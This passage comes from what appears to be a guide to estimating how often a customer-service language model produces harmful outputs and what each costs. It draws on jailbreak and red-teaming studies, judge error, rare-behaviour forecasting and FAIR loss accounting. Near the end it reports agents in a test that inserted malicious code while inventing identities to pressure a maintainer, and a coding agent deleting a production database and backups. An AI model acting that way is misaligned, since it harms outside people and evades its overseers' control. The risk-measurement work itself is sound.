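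Encouragement of self-harm counts as a harm to integrity only if integrity extends to the user's mind. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (2023) applies the triad to human thinking. It classes misinformation and gaslighting as attacks on integrity, and attempts to exhaust someone's attention or memory as attacks on availability. Under this approach, a chatbot that talked a despondent user into self-harm would violate the integrity of that user's thinking. But advertisements and good advice also change what people think, so the assessor needs a way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence. And a chatbot that merely agrees with someone who already intends self-harm may be dangerous without changing that person's thinking.

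If an assessor accepted all these readings, the integrity subtotal would mix wrong refund policies with burglaries. It would be hard to interpret a rise in that subtotal or to know which control would reduce it.

### The case that the triad is enough

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, defend a wide reading of the three categories. They distinguish safety, which concerns harm from a model's own failings, from security, which concerns harm somebody causes on purpose. They argue that confidentiality, integrity and availability are still the most meaningful way to describe both. They take integrity to rule out responses that are incorrect, unreliable or tampered with. They also expect a harmless system not to offend, discriminate or spread hate.

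Their formal argument borrows from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game that an attacker should almost never win. It uses a predicate, a test with the answer true or false:

φ(prompt, context, result)

The context is what the system supplies along with the user's prompt, such as retrieved documents. φ is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context. The attacker has stated powers, such as planting text in the context or tampering with the training data, and wins by making φ false. A leak, an error or a degraded service can each make φ false, so a single game covers confidentiality, integrity and availability.

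Systems also fail when nobody attacks them, so Villa and colleagues measure what the attacker adds:

advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − p)

Here p is the guaranteed probability of a valid result without an attacker. If p is 0.98 and an attacker wins 30 percent of games, the advantage is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. (A total risk figure needs the other 0.02 as well, since accidents cost money too.)

φ can rule out insults, burglary advice and encouragement of self-harm. But it does so because whoever defines φ has already decided that they are harmful, and the triad contributes little to that decision. Villa and colleagues call φ "not implementable", meaning that nobody can write a program that computes it. For a checklist, a bigger drawback is that φ gives no reminders. An assessor who has never thought of self-harm won't be led to it by a test for "harmless". φ also judges one exchange at a time,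 so every exchange in the voucher example could pass, and it treats a rude word and a leaked customer file as equal failures.

The definition of harm is also up to whoever sets the objectives. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that, without regulation, this is largely the developer or provider. In their example, a model trained to tell people that elephants can fly meets its objectives when it does so.

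One of their results could support a longer checklist. They show that φ can be a conjunction, φ₁ ∧ φ₂, which is true only if both parts are true. A designer can then build one component that proposes answers and another that filters them, each responsible for one part, and the combination is secure if both components are. The number of parts isn't limited to three, so φ could include "does not abuse the user" as well as "leaks nothing". *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) places confidentiality, integrity and availability under security alone, and treats safety and ethical or legal prohibitions as separate properties.

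### Misuse as a fourth heading

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal. Its categories are availability, integrity and privacy, plus "misuse enablement" for generative models. Misuse enablement means deliberately getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has imposed, such as those meant to prevent outputs that could harm others. A jailbreak to get burglary advice is an example. Integrity can then be limited to attacks that make the system fail at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants.

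The previous edition already had a fourth category. Robust Intelligence (2024), a security company, described it as "abuse violations", in which attackers use a model to create harmful media or material for cyberattacks. The 2025 definition concerns the restriction the attacker defeats rather than what the attacker makes. The older description is better for adding up harms, because a phishing e-mail does the same damage whether or not the model was restricted from writing it.

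NIST leaves out failures that happen without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. The same abusive text can therefore end up in different places:

- If a stranger plants instructions in a product review, and they make the assistant abuse anyone who asks about the product, this is an integrity violation.
- If a customer uses a jailbreak to make the assistant write abuse about a neighbour, this is misuse.
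- If the assistant turns abusive by itself, this is outside the taxonomy.

The voucher bias would also fall outside the misuse heading, unless somebody had caused it on purpose. An assessor who borrows that heading should drop the requirement for an attacker, so that its rows also cover accidents.

### Parker's six properties

Security specialists were arguing about the triad long before language models existed. Parker (1995), in *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, called it dangerously oversimplified. He had studied more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse, and he proposed six properties, each covering a loss that he thought the others did not.

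| Property | Parker's example of a loss |
|---|---|
| Availability | A saboteur removes a file's name from the computer's directories |
| Utility | Someone accidentally erases the key to the only copy of an encrypted file |
| Integrity | A supplier delivers a payments program without its check for duplicate payments |
| Authenticity | A distributor sells a book under a better-known publisher's name |
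| Confidentiality | A transmitter hidden in a cash machine broadcasts customers' PINs |
| Possession | Burglars steal every copy of a company's files and demand a ransom |

Parker reasoned that if a loss violates only one property, a list without that property will miss the loss. Some of his examples are less clear-cut than he claimed. The owner of a file that nobody can decrypt might reasonably call it unavailable, and Parker concedes that the burglary delays availability.

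Authenticity is probably the most useful addition for language models. It covers conformity to fact as well as genuine origin, and Parker complained that others had stretched integrity to include authenticity. He limited integrity to "a state of completeness, wholeness, soundness, and adherence to a code of conduct". By these definitions, a refund policy that is missing an exception lacks integrity, and a policy that the assistant made up lacks authenticity.

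Parker's definition of integrity includes following a code of conduct, but he applies that part to people, so an insult doesn't damage the integrity of information even though it breaks most codes of conduct. In the book example, he says that a publisher who acts unethically lacks integrity, while the book itself has it because it is complete and sound. His six properties all describe information, and they have no obvious place for an insult, burglary advice or encouragement of self-harm.

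Parker's method is more useful here than his list of six elements. An assessor can write down a loss that clearly ought to count, then look for a heading that covers it. If none does, the checklist needs a new heading. Parker expected this, and allowed that new technology might require more than six elements.

### Trust and autonomy

*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds two properties that concern the people who use a model. Trust is justified confidence in the model's claims. Autonomy means that people keep their independent judgement when a model helps them to decide. Encouragement of self-harm arguably violates autonomy. Burglary advice violates neither property, since the claims are true and the user has made up his own mind. Neither property protects the burglary victim. Insults don't fit either property well.

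Aydin also redefines the original three properties in terms of reasoning. Integrity becomes accurate reasoning despite inputs designed to corrupt it, and availability becomes reasoning that stays good enough to use. The five properties then overlap, since an invented citation can damage both integrity and trust, and an answer that omits a vital fact could go under integrity, availability or trust. An assessor who used all five would need a rule for choosing among them.

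The evidence for the additions is thin. Aydin, an independent researcher, ran 12,180 trials of seven kinds of weakness on seven model architectures. The trials show that many of the attacks work, but they can't show that trust is a separate property from integrity. In support of autonomy, Aydin cites a study with 151 participants in which a three-minute lesson improved security-related decisions by 7.87 percentage points. The study is evidence that training helps people, but it provides little evidence about how to classify harms.

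A harm can also be on the list and still receive a score of 0, as one does in Aydin's risk scores. Each score is the attack's success rate times its impact times a factor for the model architecture, rescaled so that the lowest of the seven results becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. The impact is 1 in every case. "Identity confusion", in which an attacker persuades a model to adopt a role that overrides its limits, scored 0 because it had the lowest result of the seven, even though its median success rate was 21.7 percent.

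### Listing harms by who suffers them

In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) start with the people who could be harmed. Their RiskCard is a short form that describes one risk, with an example of a harmful output, the conditions under which it does harm, and pairs that state who could suffer and how. They identify five groups at risk: the model's provider, developers who work with it, readers of its text, people who publish the text, and outside groups whom the text describes. Members of these outside groups may not know that the text exists.

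Derczynski and colleagues also list six types of harm. They took five from earlier work by Shelby and colleagues: misrepresentation of a group, unjust allocation of resources, worse service for some groups, harm to individuals and their relationships, and harm to society. They added the sixth, legal harm.

The card for prompt extraction covers a model that reveals proprietary information about its prompt or configuration. The developer may suffer social and financial harm, and the provider legal harm. These harms occur only if an outsider obtains the information, recognises it as genuine and acts on it. A shop that used the card would therefore expect some leaked prompts to cause no loss.

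The hate-speech card covers derogatory text about a group defined by a characteristic such as ethnicity. The text may cause psychological harm to readers and social harm to the group without any further step. It may also cause legal harm to the publisher, but only if it appears without a disavowal.

| Scheme | Extracted prompt | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| The triad | Confidentiality | No heading, unless integrity is widened |
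| Villa and colleagues | φ is false if the prompt should stay secret | φ is false |
| NIST | Privacy | Integrity or misuse if there is an attacker, otherwise none |
| Parker | Confidentiality, and exclusive possession with it | No heading |
| Aydin | Confidentiality | No clear heading |
| Derczynski and colleagues | Harm to developer and provider | Harm to readers, the group described and the publisher |

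The cards also refer to two older taxonomies. Together, these have entries close to all the outputs that were hard to classify under the triad: toxic language, unfair discrimination, help with fraud and cyberattacks, and diminished health and well-being. This list is a better source of reminders than any of the schemes based on properties of information.

Derczynski and colleagues designed the cards for people to assess harms qualitatively, so the cards need some work before anyone can add up the harms. They welcome overlapping cards, such as one for hate speech and one for misogyny, which would make a misogynistic reply count twice in a sum. Even a single card can be classified in more than one way. The paper's table places hate speech under stereotyping, while its text places it under demeaning social groups. The pairs on a card also describe one event, so a hateful reply needs a single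 row, like the shop's bulk leak, with its loss divided among the people it harms.

### A missing category counts as zero

An assessor who counted insults under a broader definition of integrity would still get the right total, but the headings also determine which questions the assessor asks. Someone who asks only the three original questions about each of the shop's assets will probably never add a row for insults. The total will then treat their expected loss as zero, as if they never occurred or caused no loss.

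Leaving out these harms can reverse a decision. Suppose the shop is choosing between two models, and harms to confidentiality, integrity and availability come to $60,000 a year for model A and $52,000 for model B, so B looks cheaper. But A insults 20 customers a year and B insults 100, and each insult costs the shop $200 in apologies and lost business. With insults included, A costs $64,000 and B costs $72,000.

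The simplest repair is a fourth part of the loss, H, for harm to people that doesn't come from damage to information or services:

L = C + I + A + H

Integrity can then keep its narrow meaning, and the questions for the new column can come from the groups on the RiskCards. A row missing from an existing column also counts as zero, but a reviewer can at least use that column's heading as a clue to where to look.

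Most of the harm under H falls on users and strangers, so the total depends heavily on whose losses the shop counts. If it counts only its own losses, burglary advice may add little to the total even though it has its own row. If the shop has no basis for estimating how often its assistant encourages self-harm, it should keep that row and mark it "not estimated", so that readers don't assume the missing number is small.

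## How often will each harmful output occur?

Suppose a tester tries 500 times to make the shop's assistant show another customer's data and succeeds 10 times, an attack success rate of 2 percent. Applying that rate to all 200,000 of the shop's conversations a year would predict 4,000 leaks, which is far too many because hardly any customers behave like the tester. In the earlier example, about 100 conversations a year came from attackers who had found a wording that could work, and about 198 came from customers who happened to ask a risky question. Two percent of those 298 conversations is about six leaks a year.

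| Quantity | What it is a count or share of | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Test attempts | 2 percent |
| Probability per real conversation | All conversations | 0.003 percent |
| Frequency | Occurrences in a year | 6 |

Only the frequency belongs in the basic formula, but published test results are nearly always shares of test attempts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes safety tests, which use a hazardous request in plain words, from jailbreak tests, which disguise the same request with an adversarial technique. Safety tests usually give a lower rate, but it still isn't the rate for ordinary customers, because every test request is hazardous.

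### From a test rate to a yearly frequency

Four numbers link the test to the year:

f = N × r × p × q

N is the number of conversations a year, and r is the share of them that are hostile or otherwise risky. The probability that a risky conversation produces the output is p, and the probability that the output then leads to a loss is q. In the sum by Burden and colleagues, r corresponds to the factors for users and conversations, and p to the factor for the model's answer.

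Take the shop's row for wrong refund policies. If 10 percent of 200,000 conversations concern refunds, the assistant gets the policy wrong in 3 percent of those, and one customer in four relies on the wrong answer, then

f = 200,000 × 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.25 = 150 a year

The assistant makes 600 false statements a year, but only 150 of them cause a loss, so the loss in the basic formula must be the average over those 150. If the shop instead averages its loss over all 600, it has already allowed for the harmless ones and should leave q out.

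The shop can read N from its logs. It can estimate r by having staff read a random sample of conversations, and p by testing. To estimate q, it could check how many customers who received a wrong answer later claimed a refund based on it. If attackers and ordinary customers differ in r or p, the shop should calculate a frequency for each group and add the two.

The frequency estimate can be no more precise than its least certain factor. A thorough test might pin down p to within a fifth, but if the share of hostile conversations could be anything from 0.1 to 1 percent, the frequency is still uncertain by a factor of ten. Further testing won't narrow that range, but reading logs for a few days might.

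### Estimating a probability from counts

If an output occurs s times in n tests, the obvious estimate of its probability is s/n. For an output that never occurred, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic for anything that could happen. Laplace's rule avoids this:

estimate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows if the assessor treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test, then averages those probabilities afterwards, weighting each by how well it fits the results. For 10 successes in 500 attempts, the rule gives 11/502, or 2.2 percent, close to the observed 2 percent. For no successes in 1,000 attempts, it gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent.

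An assessor may also want to know how high the probability could plausibly be. If each test has probability p of producing the output, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3 percent, so the harmful output could still occur about 3,000 times in a million conversations. At that rate, the shop would have 600 a year.

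The shop would need 600,000 clean tests on conversations like its customers' to bring the bound down to one occurrence a year. If it tested only the risky conversations, of which there are 298 a year, about 900 clean tests would be enough, provided that the count of 298 is right and the other conversations are safe.

Laplace's rule can badly inflate a total. Suppose a list has 100 rows, and none of the outputs on it occurred in 1,000 tests. The rule gives each row about 0.1 percent, so the rows add up to about 10 percent of all conversations, even if none of these outputs will ever occur. If the shop checked the same 1,000 conversations for all 100 outputs, it can apply the bound to the whole list. The probability that a conversation contains any of them is then at most about 0.3 percent. The shop has to use judgement to divide that among the rows.

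Both formulas assume that the tests are independent and resemble the conversations the estimate is for. Asking one question a thousand times gives a good estimate for that question but little information about other questions.

For events that the shop counts by the year, such as stoppages, the bound is 3/t after t years without one, if the underlying rate is constant. Two years without a bulk leak therefore rule out only rates above 1.5 a year, which is no comfort to a shop that expects one leak in 20 years. It has to look elsewhere, for instance at what happened to similar shops. The five rows might end up with these invented frequencies:

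| Harmful output | Basis of the estimate | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shows one customer's order to another | Tests, and a sample of the logs | 6 |
| States a wrong refund policy | Tests, logs and later refund claims | 150 |
| Issues an unwarranted refund | Audit of 400 refunds found 6; the shop pays 4,000 a year | 60 |
| Stops the service for an hour | 4 stoppages in two years | 2 |
| Leaks customer records in bulk | None so far; judgement from other shops | 0.05 |

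### Errors by the judge

Testers usually use another language model, called a judge, to classify outputs as harmful or harmless instead of reading every output themselves. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) compared judges' labels with manual analysis and found that widely used judges based on GPT-4 overestimate attack success rates by 27 percent on average.

An answer can also get past a refusal check without being useful to an attacker. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, without any jailbreak. The attack success rate was 28 percent, but the rate of answers with specific information someone could act on was only 5 percent.

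When a harmful output is rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches every real case but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. In 10,000 tests it will flag about eleven answers, ten of them harmless, and the estimated frequency will be eleven times too high. Staff can easily correct this by checking the flagged answers by hand. Missed cases are harder to correct, because someone would have to read the answers the judge didn't flag.

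### Outputs too rare to appear in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures from tests in which no failure occurred. They started from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour being tested for. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability of compliance is 0.1 percent, but a single test would almost certainly record a refusal.

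Large deployments receive more queries than any test, so they also receive riskier ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries in a regular way. Write it as 10^(−k). Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, k shrinks by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a k of 6, a one-in-a-million chance, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a k of 4. Each tenfold step then multiplies k by two thirds:

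| Number of queries | k | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001 percent |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01 percent |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2 percent |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7 percent |

The best query in the test would work once in 10,000 tries, and the best of 100,000 queries would work about once in 60. The paper converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithms of their ranks. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect such a line for many distributions.

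To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts correctly predicted three times out of four when the highest probability would exceed 50 percent.

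Calculating the total risk requires the expected number of harmful outputs, which is the sum of the elicitation probabilities over all queries. A few queries can account for most of that sum. If 99,990 queries each have a probability of one in ten million and ten each have a probability of 5 percent, the ten contribute 0.5 expected outputs and the others together contribute 0.01. A random test of 1,000 of these queries has about a 10 percent chance of including any of the ten.

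Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in a whole deployment, which is close to the expected number of harmful outputs when both are small. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20, compared with a factor of about 300 for the simpler method. An expected loss calculated from such a forecast would be off by the same factor as the forecast.

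The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The researchers suggest building the test set from past usage or a small beta test. Their largest check covered 500,000 queries, and extrapolating to billions depends on the trend remaining linear.

#### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Elicitation probabilities are expensive to measure when harmful answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single answer can hide. They put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6 percent of requests got a harmful one. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74 percent of requests got at least one. For Phi-4 the figures were 1.0 and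 27.1 percent. (The 74 percent is not a failure rate, since one harmful answer in 10,000 was enough for a request to count.)

Their method gets by with fewer samples because it takes them from an altered copy of the model. The researchers add a vector to the copy's internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They then weight each harmful answer x by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

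estimated probability = average of [P(x | original) / P(x | copy)] × h(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. Suppose only one answer is harmful, and the original writes it once in 10,000 tries while the copy writes it half the time. Each occurrence in the copy's samples gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Half the samples contain it, so the average is 0.0001, which is the original's true rate, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it. Statisticians call this importance sampling. In the paper's experiments, it matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

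Altering the activations requires the model's weights, so a company that rents access to a model would have to ask the provider for the estimates. The experiments also cover only single questions to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, so they leave out much of what companies now deploy.

An estimate for a single query assumes nothing about what users ask, but it doesn't cover rewordings of that query, which can have a very different probability of producing a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the riskiest rewording. A benchmark that contains only the original wording would miss the higher risk.

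To predict risk on new queries, they must make the same assumption as Jones and colleagues. They split 7,725 rewordings at random and used 30 percent to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were close. Each question had 25 versions, so most questions probably appeared on both sides of the split, which makes this test easier than predicting the queries of future users.

The expected number of harmful outputs differs from the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 percent, because some days have none and others have several. The basic formula uses the expected number, so if two harmful outputs occur on one day, both count.

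### Conversations of several turns

A user can work towards a forbidden answer through a series of questions that each look innocent. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use their C3LLM method to estimate how often this works for 68 harmful goals concerning cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons.

For each harmful goal, one study generates 100 related but less harmful questions and links those that are similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. It then draws 50 random sequences of questions and puts each to the model as one conversation. GPT-4o judges whether any answer reveals the harmful goal. The study uses the number of sequences that succeed to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability that a random sequence succeeds.

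They draw the sequences in four ways:

- questions at random, with a jailbreak text added to a question 20 percent of the time
- a path along the links
- a path that ends near the harmful goal
- a path that adapts, moving towards the goal after an answer and usually away from it after a refusal

For Amazon's Nova Premier, the typical interval on cybercrime with random questions was 0 to 7.1 percent, which is what no successes in 50 trials would give. The 3/n rule gives a lower upper limit of 6 percent for the same result, because it leaves 5 percent above the limit, while the two-sided interval that Wang and colleagues calculate leaves 2.5 percent. For DeepSeek-R1, the typical interval was 72.1 to 93.5 percent.

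The choice of sequences made a large difference for Claude Sonnet 4. On cybercrime, with the same harmful goals, its typical interval was 2.8 to 20.5 percent with random questions and 19.5 to 46.7 percent with the adaptive path. Each interval is valid for its own way of drawing sequences, and nobody knows which of the four ways, if any, resembles what real attackers do.

Wang and colleagues' bounds, which they describe as guarantees over a vast space of conversations, hold only for the distribution they chose, in which every question already leads towards a weapon or a crime. The intervals are evidence about p for determined attackers, but a yearly estimate also needs r, which has to come from another source. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

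### Whether anyone acts on the answer

The last factor in the chain, q, is the subject of *Expected Harm*. Its metric is

expected harm = severity × P(execution | response)

Chen and colleagues assume that a user is less likely to carry out what an answer describes as the cost of doing so rises, where cost includes money, expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. A language model rated the cost and severity of each request on short numerical scales, and people checked a sample of the cost ratings.

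They found that models refuse requests most firmly when the harm is hardest to carry out. For one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, requests of middling severity succeeded 34.4 percent of the time at the lowest cost, 6.9 percent one step up, and never at the highest. An assistant that weighed likelihood would instead be strictest where the harm is easiest to carry out.

The same pattern affects safety benchmarks. Harmful requests in two large collections of real chats had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13, while the average for requests in four common benchmarks was about 1.5 times as high. A benchmark with too many difficult crimes will make a model look safer than it is on the requests people actually send.

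This is useful evidence about which tests to run, but the cost scale doesn't give a value for q. A rating of 1 instead of 5 means an act is easier, but nobody has measured how many more people would carry it out. The metric also leaves out how many people ask and how often the model answers, so a shop would have to supply N, r and p before it could calculate a frequency.

### Ten runs in 122

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some agents in a cybersecurity exercise had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2 percent). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it.

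Multiplying 8.2 percent by anyone's yearly number of tasks would be a mistake. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat it as impossible within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The average also combines models with very different rates. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of its 43 (21 percent), and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a rate of up to 7 percent.

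Even these bounds are doubtful because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort, so the sample is closer to a few independent events than to 19.

AISI found no resulting harm, but that doesn't justify setting q to zero, since a human reviewer stopped the malicious code and AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow. A shop whose assistant has no internet access and no task that rewards breaking into anything might reasonably put its frequency far below 8 percent. The figure is still a reason for the shop to add the row and to ask what its assistant would do if a task became impossible.

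### Why a frequency goes out of date

A working wording posted on a forum, as in the earlier example, can raise r overnight.

Attackers can also try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 20 people a year each try up to 5,000 times, and an attempt works once in 1,000. Nearly all of them succeed, so the shop can expect about 20 breaches a year if each person stops after the first. If a filter halves the success rate to one in 2,000, the shop can still expect about 18. The same filter would halve the number of harmful outputs among ordinary customers, who ask once and leave. To reduce breaches by persistent attackers, the shop would do better to limit how often one account can try.

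New attack methods also raise p. Chen and colleagues used their finding about cost to design an attack that splits a difficult request into low-cost, harmless-looking parts. Against the small Llama model, it raised the success rate of an existing automated attack on AdvBench from 48 to 68 percent. Even a correct measurement of 48 percent from a month earlier would then be out of date.

A new version of the model can change every p on the list at once. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

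An update also weakens the evidence from old logs. Suppose the shop has had 600,000 conversations without a certain output. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of one a year. After an update, the shop has 20,000 conversations with the new version, again without the output, and those alone give a bound of 30 a year. The shop should use the higher bound until the new version has a longer record, unless it has good reason to think that the two versions behave alike, such as matching results on a fixed set of tests.

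## What does one harmful output cost?

The shop expects its assistant to show one customer's order to another about six times a year. To turn that frequency into an expected loss, the shop needs the average cost of one leak, which it has to add up from several sources. Staff spend time investigating, a lawyer may charge for advice, some customers may leave, and the customer whose address was leaked may suffer harm that never appears in the shop's accounts.

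### Primary and secondary losses

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating security losses in money. The Open Group, an industry consortium, defines six forms of loss in its standard for the method, *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*.

| Form of loss | What it covers | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Lost income, and wages of staff who can't work | Sales lost while the assistant is down |
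| Response | Handling the event | Investigation, legal defence |
| Replacement | Replacing assets, and covering losses from fraud | An unwarranted refund |
| Fines and judgments | Penalties, court awards and settlements | Compensation to a customer |
| Competitive advantage | Future business lost with a secret or other edge over competitors | A leak of the prices its suppliers charge |
| Reputation | Future business lost because outsiders think less of the organisation | Customers who leave after a leak |

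FAIR also divides a loss into two stages. The primary loss follows directly from the event, and usually consists of productivity, response and replacement costs. The secondary loss follows if customers, regulators or other outsiders react against the organisation. In The Open Group's example, the primary loss is what a payment processor pays to recover from a breach. Customers who suffer credit fraud then demand relief, and the cost of credit monitoring and lawsuits is a secondary loss.

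Only some events provoke a reaction, so the average loss is

L = primary loss + P(reaction | event) × secondary loss

Suppose the shop spends $1,200 in staff time on each leaked order. One customer in five takes the matter further, which costs the shop another $19,000: $9,000 for legal advice, $6,000 in compensation and $4,000 in lost business. The average loss per leaked order is $1,200 + 0.2 × $19,000 = $5,000.

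Secondary losses belong in the same row as the event that caused them. If the shop added a separate row for lawsuits, it would count the $9,000 and the $6,000 twice. Secondary losses can also cause further losses. The Open Group gives the extreme example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002 as reactions accumulated.

### Whose losses count

The Open Group always measures loss from the perspective of the "primary stakeholder", the organisation that owns the asset or is accountable for it. A customer's suffering counts only if the customer, or someone acting for them, makes the organisation pay. In the shop example, a leak that nobody complains about costs $1,200, even if a stranger then turns up at the customer's door.

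An assessor who counts everyone's losses can't simply add the customer's harm to the shop's $5,000 loss, because part of that loss is a gain to other people.

| Part of the average loss | The shop alone | Everyone affected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Legal advice (one case in five) | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Compensation (one case in five) | $1,200 | $0 |
| Lost business (one case in five) | $800 | $0 |
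| Harm to the customer, before compensation | $0 | $4,000 |
| Total | $5,000 | $7,000 |

The compensation moves money from the shop to the customer, so it cancels out in a total that includes both of them. The lost business cancels out if a competitor makes the same profit on the customers who leave. Without these two corrections, the right-hand total would be $9,000.

Whether a control is worth buying can depend on whose losses are counted. Suppose a filter costs $36,000 a year and stops all six leaks. It saves the shop $30,000 but saves everyone together, including the shop, $42,000, so it is worth buying only if everyone's losses are counted.

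An unwarranted refund shows the opposite pattern. If the assistant wrongly refunds $70 and staff spend $10 worth of time on it, the shop loses $80. The customer gains $70, so the combined loss is only $10, unless the assessor decides that a dishonest customer's gain shouldn't count.

### What documented incidents cost

#### A wrong answer about fares

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 over one false statement by its chatbot. In November 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, but the tribunal disagreed.

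Most of that sum, C$650.88, is the difference between what Moffatt paid for two flights and the bereavement fare. The rest is C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The award doesn't include the wages of the airline staff who exchanged e-mails with Moffatt over several months and then defended the claim. If the airline had refunded the difference at once, it would have saved C$161.14 in interest and fees, plus most of that staff time.

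C$812 would still be too high as an average, because few customers go to a tribunal over a wrong answer. Suppose the shop spends $35 in staff time on each customer who relied on a wrong refund policy, and one in 200 of them brings a claim that costs the shop $1,000. The average loss per customer is then $35 + $1,000/200 = $40.

#### A fine that no longer stands

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024, but the fine no longer stands and shouldn't be used as the price of a confidentiality failure. The Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. OpenAI had gained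 a recognised establishment in Ireland before the Italian authority issued its decision, so the case should have gone to the Irish regulator, which may still take up the alleged violations.

Even if the fine had survived, the full €15 million could not have served as the cost of a leak. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the leak behind the case let some users see the titles of other users' conversations in March 2023. The authority objected to OpenAI's failure to report that breach, but also to the legal basis for training, the privacy policy, the lack of age checks and a missing public information campaign. The titles also came from stored conversations, not from a model's answers.

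#### Deleted data and lost orders

Published figures for availability harms are often in hours or orders, which the assessor has to convert into money. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, but the outage effectively halted business for some clients. PocketOS would bear those clients' losses only if the clients demanded compensation or left.

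The cost of a deletion depends heavily on whether the data can be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped months of work on a finished season. If the producers have no other copy, they will have to pay editors for months of work to replace it, on top of whatever they lose by missing the release date.

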